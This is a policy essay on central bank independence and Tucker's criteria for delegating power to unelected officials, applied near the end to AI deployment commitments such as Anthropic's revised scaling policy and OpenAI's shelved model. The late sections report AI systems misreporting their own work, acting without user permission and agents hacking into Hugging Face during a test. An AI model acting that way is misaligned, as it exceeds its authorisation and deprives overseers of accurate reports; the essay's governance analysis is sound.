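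Burns's diary contains no admission that he gave in. The economist Robert Hetzel has argued that Burns sincerely blamed inflation on things like union power rather than monetary policy, in which case he might have kept rates low without prompting. His colleagues' votes are evidence against this. Between Burns's appointment and the 1972 election, members of the Fed's rate-setting committee cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy. After the election, 12 of the 17 dissents were for easier policy. Burns therefore moved from the loose side of his committee to the tight side after Nixon won.

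Drechsel then used a statistical model of how meetings, interest rates, prices and output move together over time. He defined a burst of pressure as an event that increases the number of meetings, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and he required the model to treat such a burst as the main cause of the meetings in late 1971. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, leaves prices about 7% higher after a decade, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. He found little evidence that output rose and no effect on unemployment.

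Drechsel's method assumes that political pressure raises prices, so the new findings are the size and persistence of the rise and the effect on output, about which the model assumes nothing. An ordinary interest rate cut increased output in these estimates. Pressure from a president raised expected inflation much more than an ordinary cut did, as the theory predicts when people can see the government pressing the central bank. People allow for the inflation in advance, so the pressure does not produce a boom.

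The estimates rely heavily on one president, Richard Nixon, but Drechsel obtained similar results after adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. He also checked whether the model was picking up other events of 1971, such as the end of the dollar's link to gold, and found that a general inflationary shock in that year raised prices only briefly. Pressure added a good deal to inflation under Johnson, Nixon, Ford and Carter, and almost nothing under Clinton.

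### Britain and Turkey

Britain's reform offers unusually direct evidence on inflation expectations. On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won the general election, Chancellor Gordon Brown announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Few investors had expected this so soon. The gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds indicates how much inflation investors expect. Over a ten-year horizon, it narrowed by roughly half a percentage point within weeks.

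The new committee had no track record yet, so investors were responding to the change in who would set interest rates. A slow repeal process protects holders of long-dated bonds least, yet they seem to have thought that no government would dare to take the power back. But Brown also raised the interest rate by a quarter of a point on the same day, and the new Labour government had a reputation to overcome, so some of the fall may have been relief about Labour rather than a judgement on independence. Actual inflation had already come down after the government adopted an inflation target in 1992, so the reform did more to keep inflation low than to bring it down.

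Turkey moved the other way without repealing the 2001 law that had strengthened its central bank's independence. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who maintained that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed governors in July 2019, November 2020 and March 2021. The third had raised the bank's interest rate to 19% two days earlier. His successor began cutting the rate in September 2021, when inflation was close to 20%, and the lira collapsed. By October 2022 official inflation had passed 85%, while the bank's rate stood at 10.5%. Turkey changed governor twice more by February 2024, for a total of five changes in under five years. The bank raised its rate to 50% before inflation came down substantially.

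Turkey is the clearest recent example of what the turnover figures measure. It is weaker evidence about institutions in general, because Erdoğan held an unusual theory of inflation. A president who wanted a small boom before an election would have stopped well before inflation reached 85%. The dismissals mattered because they removed the people who would have refused to apply his theory.

### The inflation of 2021–2023

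Independent central banks also failed to keep inflation near target after the pandemic. In October 2022, when Turkish inflation peaked, inflation reached 11.1% in the United Kingdom and 10.6% in the euro area. American inflation had peaked at 9.1% in June. Disrupted supply chains and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine explain much of this inflation, but not all of it. The Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, by which time inflation was almost 8%.

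No president ordered that delay. The Fed's officials expected inflation to fade by itself, and they were wrong. The previous section's case for independence concerns officials who are tempted to break a promise, but independence doesn't protect against honest officials who misread the economy. An independent central bank can make a large mistake that no one can quickly overrule.

The recovery was more encouraging. The Fed raised its rate above 5% by the middle of 2023, and American inflation fell to about 3% while unemployment stayed below 4%. British inflation was back at 2% by May 2024. This looks like what a credible central bank should be able to achieve, a fall in inflation without a large rise in unemployment. Debelle and Fischer could not find this in the Bundesbank's record. Falling energy prices also helped, so credibility can't explain the whole result. But Turkey faced the same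 world energy market, and its inflation was still far above 50% in early 2024.

### Pressure on the Federal Reserve since 2025

President Donald Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates. In January 2026 his Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over a building renovation and his testimony to Congress about it. The department dropped the case in April, according to *The Real Threat to Fed Independence*, an opinion piece in City Journal. Trump also tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, but the Supreme Court ruled in June that he could not.

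Kevin Warsh, whom Trump chose, has been Fed chair since 22 May 2026. He had called for lower rates in 2025, but at his first meeting, in June, the committee voted unanimously to hold its rate between 3.5% and 3.75%. WTOP's *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026) reported that nearly half of the Fed's 19 policymakers favoured higher rates by the end of the year. Asked on 1 July whether Trump should expect to be disappointed, Warsh replied that the Fed would remain independent. Traders put the odds of a rate increase in September at 70%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Fed's Warsh vows to 'disappoint' anyone who thinks he will tolerate inflation*.

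Inflation was then well above the 2% target. Consumer prices had risen by 4.2% in the year to May, largely because the war with Iran had made petrol more expensive. According to The Straits Times' *US Fed chair Warsh says inflation risks are down, vows price stability*, the Fed's preferred measure stood at 4.1%, and was still 3.4% without food and energy, so petrol was not the only cause.

The evidence from expected inflation is mixed. In May, City Journal wrote that bond investors seemed to be betting on higher inflation and a less independent Fed. By the start of July, expected inflation was lower than a month earlier in both surveys and bond prices. Warsh's tougher tone may have helped, but peace talks with Iran were also lowering petrol prices in those weeks. Political pressure on the Fed may still have done damage, since Drechsel estimates that expectations respond only after a long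 delay. Counting meetings may also miss this kind of pressure. Fed chairs' calendars record only nine contacts with Trump in his first term, when he made many of his demands on Twitter.

### What another field can borrow from this record

The evidence suggests that central bank independence lowers average inflation somewhat, provided that politicians respect it in practice and some powerful group would object if they didn't. To reach even this qualified conclusion, economists needed data from dozens of countries with different laws, over several decades in which those laws and the people in office changed. They also had a single measure of the outcome, the inflation rate, which governments already published regularly. They could have learned very little from a committee's decision in any one year, or even from a bad period like 2021–2023.

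Few areas of government produce a record like this. Only a handful of countries have companies that train frontier models, no statistical office publishes a regular figure for how well those models have been deployed, and a first deployment of transformative AI might happen only once. Someone who wants to hand such decisions to protected officials can use the reasoning behind central bank independence, but can't rely on its statistics as evidence. They would also have to say who would defend those officials when a government wanted to remove them. The bankers in Posen's account had money at stake in low inflation, but it isn't obvious who has a similar stake in cautious deployment.

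## When may unelected officials hold insulated power?

Keeping inflation low doesn't by itself give central bankers the right to decide who is harmed in the process. Voters can remove a government that fails them and go on supporting the political system, but they can't remove a central banker. Paul Tucker, who spent three decades at the Bank of England, thinks this gradually erodes trust in government unless people understand why some officials hold power without standing for election. His book *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018) therefore proposes the Principles for Delegation, criteria for whether and how a legislature should give power to an independent agency. He counts an agency as independent only if it controls its own policy instruments, its leaders have secure jobs, and its budget doesn't need approval every year. The Federal Reserve meets this definition, but several American regulators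 commonly called independent don't, because Congress can put pressure on them through their annual budgets.

### Why expertise is not enough

People often defend independent agencies by saying their work is too technical for politicians. Tucker agrees that such agencies need experts, but points out in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. Britain set interest rates this way in the mid-1990s. The Governor of the Bank of England advised the Chancellor at monthly meetings, and the public could read the minutes a few weeks later. In May 1995 the Governor recommended a rise and the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, refused.

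Gordon Brown gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, and expected inflation then fell. The change did not make the Bank's economists any more expert. To the extent that independence explains the fall, investors valued the fact that a minister could no longer reject the Bank's advice.

Tucker's own argument for insulated delegation is therefore that it makes commitments credible. An official who doesn't need votes but cares about a professional reputation has reason to stick to a goal that a minister would be tempted to abandon. This works only if other people know the goal and can see whether the official met it. It also assumes that the goal belongs to the public, so Tucker wants a wide public debate, centred on the legislature, before anyone insulates an agency from politics.

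### The seven criteria

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* (2018) reprints Tucker's criteria from his book. After that public debate, a legislature should insulate an agency only if all seven hold:

1. The legislature can specify the goal. Otherwise officials choose it themselves, and nobody can tell whether they have met it. American law instructs the Federal Communications Commission to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity", which could justify almost any decision.
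2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. This stops a temporary majority from putting its own programme beyond the reach of the next one. Tucker observes that nobody seriously campaigns for high inflation or more financial crises, whereas Americans are divided over environmental policy.
3. The government has trouble committing itself to a settled policy. If it doesn't, voters lose control over the decision and get nothing in return.
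4. The agency's instruments are likely to work, and experts outside the agency can judge the results. Without this, officials may be experimenting on the public, and only their own colleagues could spot their mistakes.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that materially shift political power. People who lose from such choices should be able to vote against whoever made them. Tucker gives tax and social security as examples.
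6. The legislature can oversee the agency. Its committees must be able to judge how well the officials do their job and, separately, whether the law that gave them the job still makes sense. Excellent officials may be carrying out a bad law.
7. Society can reward good officials with esteem. People whom no politician can easily dismiss need some other reason to stick to the mandate.

The ban on big distributional choices is the hardest criterion to apply, because almost every public decision helps some people more than others. As Morris (2025) explains in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, Tucker allows an agency's decisions to have distributional effects, provided the mandate determines what officials should do when they face a distributional choice. This rules out first-order value trade-offs, meaning choices between different people's basic interests or values that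 the mandate has not settled. A legislature that ranked stable prices above jobs would have made such a choice itself, whereas one that told officials to pursue both, with no further guidance, would have left the choice to them.

Outside experts can also be less independent than they look. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the international Basel rules let banks use their own risk models to set their capital requirements. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. According to a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest, the rules encouraged banks to underestimate their risks, and many of the experts behind the rules came from those same banks. As a result, too few of the experts had a reason to object.

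An agency that fails the test doesn't always have to lose its independence. Tucker recommends clarifying its mandate or improving oversight if that would solve the problem. If nothing could bring the agency into line with the criteria, he thinks elected politicians should take the power back. He also thinks it is a mistake for politicians to keep a power that an independent agency could legitimately use better.

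Few agencies would pass every criterion. Tucker admits that legislatures almost never specify goals as clearly as he would like, according to The American Interest, which treats the criteria as a guide to good practice. Baltensperger (2018) warns in *Tucker, Paul*, a generally admiring review, that such principles are easier to state than to apply. Words like "big" and "materially" leave much room for disagreement about any actual agency.

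### How to design the agency

Tucker adds design rules for agencies that pass. The legislature must set an objective that it can monitor. If it sets several, it must rank them so that officials pursue a lower one only as far as the higher one allows. The European Central Bank's mandate ranks its objectives, but the Federal Reserve's does not.

Tucker's example of an objective that nobody can monitor is bank supervision. Supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a bank's health, and their legal duty is usually a vague one such as "safety and soundness", so a legislature can't tell whether they are doing the job well until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values.

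Other rules limit what any one person can do. A committee should make the decisions, with one vote per member. Terms should be long and staggered, and more than one politician should have a say in appointments, so that nobody can fill the committee with allies. Britain's monetary policy committee falls short on appointments, because the Chancellor alone appoints its four outside members. Tucker would also forbid independent agencies to create criminal offences or impose ruinous fines, and would let them restrict people's freedom no more than their objective requires.

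The agency should publish the principles it will follow when using its discretion, along with enough data for outsiders to check its forecasts. If it has two jobs, such as setting interest rates and supervising banks, each should have its own committee, with most members serving on only one. Otherwise officials may concentrate on whichever job gets more attention. Tucker also expects officials to keep quiet about political questions outside their mandate.

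Emergencies need their own rules, because an agency may be able to contain a disaster only by going beyond what anyone intended. If the agency has the legal power to act but legislators never imagined that use, it should consult elected politicians first. Tucker thinks the European Central Bank should have done this. If the agency lacks the power, only elected politicians should grant it, and they should state whether the agency remains independent while using it. Nobody should suspend an agency's independence informally.

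Any override must be written into law, and politicians who use it must do so openly. Australia has had such a law since 1959. If the treasurer and the Reserve Bank of Australia cannot agree, the Bank explains its position in writing, and the treasurer may ask the governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice, to impose a policy. The government must formally accept responsibility for the policy, and the treasurer must present the order to Parliament with statements from both sides. No government has ever completed this process.

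Two Australian treasurers have threatened to use the government's power to override the Reserve Bank. Morris reports that Paul Keating did so in the late 1980s to make the Bank raise interest rates faster, the opposite of what the theory predicts a politician would do. John Howard did so in 1982 to get the Bank to release money for home loans, which looks much more like the popular favours that independence is meant to prevent. A government review in 2023 recommended abolishing the override, partly because of the danger of such threats, but Parliament kept it.

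Morris welcomes threats to use the override because they make the Bank and the government talk to each other. But a private threat avoids the publicity that is supposed to discipline anyone who uses the override. Morris also cites Stasavage and Keefer, who found that independent central banks reduce inflation more where several political actors can block each other. This finding supports an override that needs wide agreement more than one that a single cabinet controls.

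### Why not an independent tax agency?

Commitment problems occur throughout government, including in taxation, flood defence and patents. If a commitment problem were enough to justify delegating a decision to insulated officials, elected politicians would have very little left to decide.

In his 1997 Foreign Affairs article *Is Government Too Political?*, the economist Alan Blinder accepted part of that conclusion. He had been a White House economic adviser until June 1994 and then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve until January 1996, and he found the contrast stark. At the White House, a discussion might begin with which policy was best for the public, but it soon turned to politics. Blinder argued that the case for keeping politicians away from interest rates also applied to taxation, because both subjects are technical, their effects take time, and good policy often hurts before it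 helps. He concluded that an independent agency could take over parts of tax policy. In 1999 an Australian business group proposed a similar agency, which would set taxes within limits fixed by the legislature.

This is less eccentric than it sounds, since a legislature could still decide how much revenue to raise and how much of it should come from the rich. But the remaining details also determine who pays. A fuel tax and a tax on city parking might raise the same amount from each income group but fall on very different people. Tucker replies to Blinder that the public doesn't want independent agencies to make big choices about distribution or basic values. That reply appeals to what citizens already feel, and it wouldn't persuade someone who thought Congress was making those choices badly.

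Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), took a different approach and asked which kind of official would have the better incentives for a given task. In their model, the result of a policy, y, depends on the official's ability θ, luck ε and effort a:

y = θ + ε + a

Nobody knows the official's ability beforehand, and outsiders see only the result. The bureaucrat wants outsiders to think as highly of that ability as possible, either to get a future job or out of pride. The politician wants to be re-elected, which requires only a result at least as good as voters would expect from an average replacement.

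Each of them works until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. If σθ² is the variance of ability, σε² is the variance of luck, and C′(a) is the cost of a little more effort, this means:

Bureaucrat: C′(a) = σθ² / (σθ² + σε²)

Politician: C′(a) = 1 / √(2π(σθ² + σε²))

Here is what happens if the total cost of effort is ½a², so that C′(a) equals a:

| Variance of ability | Variance of luck | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
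|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The levels depend on how much each official values the reward, so only the changes between rows matter. If ability varies more, a good result is better evidence of talent, so the bureaucrat works harder. The politician works less, because the election now depends more on talent and less on effort. This favours bureaucrats for technical tasks, where voters can't easily tell in advance who is competent. If luck matters more, results are harder to monitor and both officials work less, so the model gives no general reason to prefer a politician in that case. Tucker's demand for a monitorable goal therefore has to be justified by voters' ability to at least remove a politician.

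Alesina and Tabellini conclude that when a task consists purely of dividing money between groups, voters who didn't yet know which group they would belong to would generally prefer a bureaucrat, provided that someone could instruct the bureaucrat to be fair. A politician would use the money to build a winning coalition. This seems to contradict Tucker, but people disagree about what is fair, so a legislature would have to define fairness before giving the instruction. By doing so, it would make the choice that Tucker wants elected politicians to make.

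Their companion paper is about officials who have several tasks at once. Politicians do better when policy has to adapt to changing circumstances and time inconsistency is unlikely to matter, or when compensating the losers is important. A government can combine a painful reform with a tax cut for the people it hurts, but an agency with one instrument usually can't. Bureaucrats do better when powerful interests have a lot at stake.

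Alesina and Tabellini argue that, in practice, politicians keep control of policies that attract campaign contributions, such as trade, and delegate risky ones so that someone else will take the blame. In 2003, for example, when a journalist asked Howard, by then prime minister, about a rise in interest rates, he replied that it wasn't his job to explain the Reserve Bank's decision. The fact that many governments have made their central banks independent is therefore weak evidence that they were right to.

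### Four American agencies

The Federal Housing Finance Agency is a clear case of bad delegation, according to The American Interest. Congress created it in July 2008 to oversee Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that supported much of the American mortgage market. It gave the agency a single head who could be removed only for cause, and funding that didn't depend on annual approval. The agency was supposed to extend home ownership, limit risk and protect the financial system. Those aims conflict, because lending to people with small savings helps them buy homes but makes defaults more likely. Congress therefore left an unelected official to decide which families should find it easier to get a mortgage.

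In 2018, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, who write Money and Banking, applied Tucker's criteria to three other agencies, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Federal Reserve has separate responsibilities for monetary policy and for the resilience of the financial system. The SEC regulates the markets for shares and bonds. Congress set up the CFPB after the financial crisis to protect customers of banks and other lenders.

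| Agency and task | Can outsiders judge success? | Commitment problem? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, monetary policy | Largely | Yes | Unranked goals, and asset purchases with uncertain effects |
| Federal Reserve, financial resilience | With difficulty | Yes | No measurable standard, and much of the information is secret |
| SEC, fair markets | Mandate is broad | Not a serious one | Little reason for full independence |
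| SEC, financial resilience | With difficulty | Yes | Politicians can influence it |
| CFPB, consumer protection | Unclear | Not established | No political agreement about its task |

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz suggest that Congress could give the Fed a measurable standard for financial resilience. Following Tucker, they say the standard might specify how often society is willing to risk a crisis like that of 2008. Politicians would then choose the level of risk, and officials would try to keep to it. But such crises are rare, so it could take generations to find out whether officials had succeeded.

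The SEC has wide discretion, but politicians retain influence over it. Congress made financial fraud a crime in 1934, but the SEC's own actions made insider trading a crime decades later. Tucker's design rules would forbid an independent agency to create a crime in this way. The SEC's commissioners have open party loyalties, and its chair usually resigns when a new president takes office. This closeness to politics suits an agency that has to balance investors' interests against those of companies. It is less suitable for the task of restraining booming markets, because politicians would rather let a boom continue. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz therefore raise the possibility of separating the two tasks, as Britain did in 2012.

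Tucker and the two economists agree that the CFPB received too much independence. The Federal Reserve funded it outside the annual budget process, and a single director made its decisions. But its legal protection didn't last in practice because Republicans and Democrats disagreed about what it should do. After the 2016 election, the president's own budget director took over as its acting head.

Both the Federal Reserve and the CFPB fail some of the criteria, yet Cecchetti and Schoenholtz want only the Fed to stay fully independent. They think the Fed's commitment problem is serious enough to outweigh its vague goals and experimental tools. That judgement is reasonable, but Tucker's test isn't supposed to work that way. If one strong criterion can make up for several weak ones, the test no longer gives a yes or no answer, and the result depends largely on who weighs the criteria.

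### Does monetary policy pass?

Morris argues that even ordinary interest rate decisions fail the test, because they involve big distributional choices. A rate rise reduces inflation partly by weakening demand for workers. Some people lose their jobs and others accept lower pay, while the benefit of stable prices goes to everyone. Morris describes this as a transfer from workers to owners of businesses, and from borrowers to banks. But inflation also redistributes money, for instance from savers to borrowers and from people whose wages lag behind prices to their employers, so leaving interest rates alone would have losers too.

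Asset purchases are harder to defend. After 2008 several central banks created money to buy bonds, mostly government ones, to lower long-term interest rates. This also raised the prices of shares, houses and other assets, so people who already owned a lot gained the most. Van 't Klooster cites an estimate that the Bank of England's purchases added about £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households and £350,000 to that of the richest tenth. The Bank economists who made the estimate stressed that the gains were broadly similar as a percentage of households' existing wealth. That is a fair point about inequality as it is usually measured, but Parliament had never voted for a policy with such an effect.

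The purchases also brought the Bank closer to the government it was supposed to be independent of. Lastra (2025) reports in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis* that the purchases reached about 40% of Britain's annual output and that the Treasury covered any losses. In 2021 Lord Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, told a House of Lords committee that the purchases made it easy for the government to run large deficits. This differs sharply from the theory that an independent central bank protects the public from a government that wants to print money.

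Mandates leave central banks with many of these choices. Van 't Klooster divides their work into four steps: turning the mandate into measurable objectives, choosing a strategy and instruments, setting the interest rate, and trading in financial markets to put the decision into effect. Tucker describes officials pursuing a goal that others have set, which fits the third step best. In the second step, the European Central Bank's governing council can adopt new methods by a two-thirds majority. The bank may lend against "adequate" collateral, but the law doesn't define the term. The bank relied on private credit ratings to judge government bonds. This seemingly technical choice helped determine which governments could borrow cheaply, and van 't Klooster notes that it contributed to Europe's debt crisis.

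The political theorist Leah Downey worries that delegation weakens legislatures. As Morris reports, Downey argues that the idea that monetary policy is neutral encouraged Congress to do nothing, and that its power over the subject is weakening as a result. She wants elected politicians to regularly review what they have delegated, to whom and on what terms. In Tucker's terms, a legislature that met the oversight criterion when it created an agency might fail it thirty years later.

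Peter Dietsch, François Claveau and Clément Fontan criticised central banks in their 2018 book *Do Central Banks Serve the People?* for neglecting how their policies affect inequality. Van 't Klooster also cites them on the problem that central bank researchers write most of the literature on independence and are reluctant to challenge it. This makes Tucker's demand for experts outside the agency harder to meet. It is also a reason for some caution about the evidence that independence lowers inflation, although critics such as Posen and McCallum have had no trouble getting attention.

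Defenders reply that the effects of interest rates even out over time. Borrowers lose when rates rise and gain when they fall, and monetary policy can't keep unemployment below its natural level in the long run. Tucker writes that this last idea once seemed to remove the awkward choice between jobs and stable prices, so politicians didn't need day-to-day control. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks a minister could use interest rates to create jobs permanently, but a weaker one to someone who loses a job in a recession, since somebody else may get the work in the next boom. Van 't Klooster also points to research suggesting that recessions can do lasting damage to employment and wages.

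Elected governments can also offset what the central bank does. If higher interest rates hurt people with mortgages, a finance minister can cut their taxes or raise benefits. Tucker wants governments to measure these effects and deal with them. Morris answers that if governments are responsible for the consequences, they should have a say in the decisions. But the commitment problem would return if a minister had to approve each rate rise. A government can compensate borrowers afterwards without making anyone doubt that the central bank will control inflation. In practice, it may not bother, especially if it can blame the central bank.

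Narrower mandates are another possible remedy. The economist Charles Goodhart argues that a central bank with a single goal faces far fewer trade-offs than one with several. Pinnow, another scholar whom Morris discusses, would give a central bank only as much discretion as the commitment problem requires, and would write rules as detailed as a manual. Elected politicians could take back control temporarily by declaring an economic emergency. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz would set clear principles for asset purchases and restrict the purchases most likely to favour one group over another. Tucker would have the legislature decide in calm times what the bank may buy and who covers its losses.

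Van 't Klooster doubts that rules can limit officials' discretion very much, because legislators can't foresee every situation and have many other things to do. He accepts that unelected officials will sometimes make important political choices, and he thinks a democracy may decide to let them. But he would widen central banks' mandates beyond price stability, have the mandates explain how to weigh conflicting goals, and give governments more influence over the choice of instruments. He also points out that private bankers decide who gets a loan, often with life-changing consequences, and that few people call this undemocratic. The comparison shows that a power taken from an independent agency needn't go to elected politicians, but it doesn't justify making an agency any less accountable.

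In 2017 Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told Tucker that the commitment problem had lost its force because inflation was too low rather than too high. Tucker answered that politicians would have struggled to keep interest rates very low after 2008 because savers, who vote in large numbers, hated them. Investors might also have feared that the government would go on to inflate away its debts. High inflation returned after the pandemic, which undermined Summers's premise. It would be risky to abolish an institution whenever the problem it was designed for seems to have gone away.

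Tucker also makes a constitutional argument. Inflation works like a tax because it shrinks the government's debts at its lenders' expense, so a president who controlled the money supply could impose that tax without asking Congress. Morris asks why unelected officials should have this power if elected ones shouldn't. The best answer is that central bankers have less reason to abuse it because they can't spend the proceeds on getting re-elected, though this doesn't give them a democratic claim to the power.

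Interest rate decisions come closest to passing Tucker's test in a system like Britain's, where elected politicians set the inflation target and can override the central bank in an emergency. The rate-setting committee still decides how many jobs to risk, but the government can help borrowers who lose out, and the committee can soon reverse a mistake. Large asset purchases fit the test less well, because the central bank may have to choose which groups gain without instructions from politicians, and it can't easily take those gains back.

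## Is there a commitment problem in AI deployment that delegation would solve?

Tucker would insulate an agency from politics only if the government has trouble committing to a settled policy. Promises about AI deployment are hard to keep for several reasons, and an insulated official can't remove all of them. One is time inconsistency, because a promise to hold back an unsafe model becomes harder to keep once the developer has spent the money to train it. Another is short-sightedness, which leads leaders to release a model early because an election or a share sale is coming. A third is racing, in which each developer deploys because its rival might, although both would rather wait.

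### A finished model is hard to refuse

Suppose a regulator announces that no model with a certain dangerous ability may go on sale without safeguards. The developer must decide whether to pay for them while it is still building the model. This resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, in which people build houses because they expect the government to protect them afterwards. A developer can likewise skip the safeguards, expecting the regulator to allow the model on sale once it is finished.

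In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model's benefits are worth 6. Its expected harm is 5 without safeguards and 1 with them, and the safeguards cost 2. The table leaves out training costs because they are the same in every case.

| Developer | Regulator | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Builds safeguards | Allows release | 3 |
| Skips safeguards | Allows release | 1 |
| Skips safeguards | Refuses release | 0 |

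The regulator wants the outcome worth 3. But if the developer has skipped the safeguards, allowing release is better than refusing it, so a regulator that weighs only costs and benefits will allow it. The developer foresees this and skips the safeguards to save money. Society ends up with 1 instead of 3, even though the regulator is honest and understands the risks. The analogy with inflation holds because what the developer does today depends on what it expects the regulator to do later.

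Only moderate dangers create this problem. In the example, safeguards are worth building if the harm without them exceeds 3, but the regulator will approve a finished model that lacks them if that harm is below 6. If the harm were 8, the regulator would be better off refusing even a finished model, so the developer would believe the threat and build the safeguards. A regulator that expects a catastrophe can therefore make a credible threat, though it may struggle to persuade others that its forecast is right.

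It also matters whether the developer can add safeguards later. If it can, the regulator will insist on them as long as the harm to society from the delay is less than 2. A developer can give a finished model a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but better security won't help once somebody has stolen the weights.

An official with a secure job would also waive the rule if they considered only this one model. Job security helps only because the official will still be there for the next model. Waiving the rule gains 1 now, but if the next developer responds by skipping its safeguards, society loses 2. An official who gives the next model more than half the weight of this one should refuse, while a minister who may soon be out of office might not. This is an argument for insulated delegation where similar decisions come up often, as they do for models above a capability threshold. It is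 much weaker for a first deployment of transformative AI, which may have no comparable successor.

Developers' own promises can weaken in a similar way. Suppose training costs 5, sales would bring in 8, and release without safeguards would cost the company 4 in lawsuits and lost trust. A company that expected to release without safeguards would not start the project, because it would lose 1 overall. But it might start if it believed the safeguards would be ready in time. If they aren't, the 5 is already spent, and releasing the model anyway brings in a net 4.

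### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it could keep the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a pledge to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without that pledge.

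Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some later safeguards were more than any single company could implement alone. RAND, a research institute, had judged that its highest standard for protecting model weights from the most capable states was not yet possible to meet.

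Changing a plan because the facts have changed is not time inconsistency. The house builders on the flood plain could predict from the start that the government would give in. Anthropic could predict only part of what happened. It had recognised that it probably couldn't provide some of the later safeguards alone, and it hoped governments would be helping by then. They weren't, so the company faced a burden it had known was possible.

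The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote contained an escape clause, which originally covered an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival heading for a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although he accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

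In a discussion of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, an online forum, one critic replied that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. McCallum made the same objection to central bank contracts, but a government at least needs a legislature's approval to repeal a central bank law, while Anthropic needed only its own approval to change its commitment.

The specialists Williams and Freund write that they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which is one reason the change to the pledge worried them less than it worried others. Other people say they relied on the pledge, even in choosing their careers, though Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this. The change may also have damaged trust in other AI companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that some outsiders concluded that no AI laboratory's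 safety commitments were worth anything.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had a finished model that would have required it to either pause or break the pledge, and it kept its existing safeguards. Its main justification was that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Time inconsistency may have played some part, since a company that expected to break a promise would have good reason to withdraw it early, but the case is better evidence of a race between developers than of time inconsistency.

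Anthropic's old policy also created a conflict of interest that delegation could reduce. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic says it took the cautious view in doubtful cases and applied the safeguards. An outside body with no revenue at stake would still be better placed to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, even if the problem of competition remained unsolved.

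### OpenAI holds back a finished model

OpenAI did almost the opposite in September 2026. It cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in internal safety tests. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without the user's permission or used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI announced the cancellation one day before its annual conference for software developers.

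OpenAI had already trained the model when it shelved the release, so time inconsistency would have predicted the opposite decision. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting honestly on its work (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had set that bar itself, and no regulator enforced it.

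Still, OpenAI gave up less by holding the model back than it might seem. Its earlier Astra model remained on sale, so it lost an upgrade rather than a whole product. Customers don't want software that misreports its own work, so selling the new model might have been bad business even if nobody cared about safety. The delay was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later. This fits the earlier example, in which a decision-maker insists on safeguards if it loses little by waiting.

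OpenAI also had a reputation to repair. During the summer, hundreds of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while attempting a cybersecurity test. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Another incident soon after a release would have been very damaging. Barro and Gordon showed that fear of losing a good reputation can make a government keep its word without a formal commitment, and the same fear may have influenced OpenAI. It would have less influence on a developer that no longer needed anyone's trust because its model was so valuable.

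### Elections and share prices

A minister close to an election may give more weight to the jobs and investment a new model brings now than to the harm it might do in five years. Officials who cannot easily be dismissed could resist that temptation, just as central bankers can resist cutting interest rates before a vote. In both cases, this argument for delegation is separate from the one based on time inconsistency.

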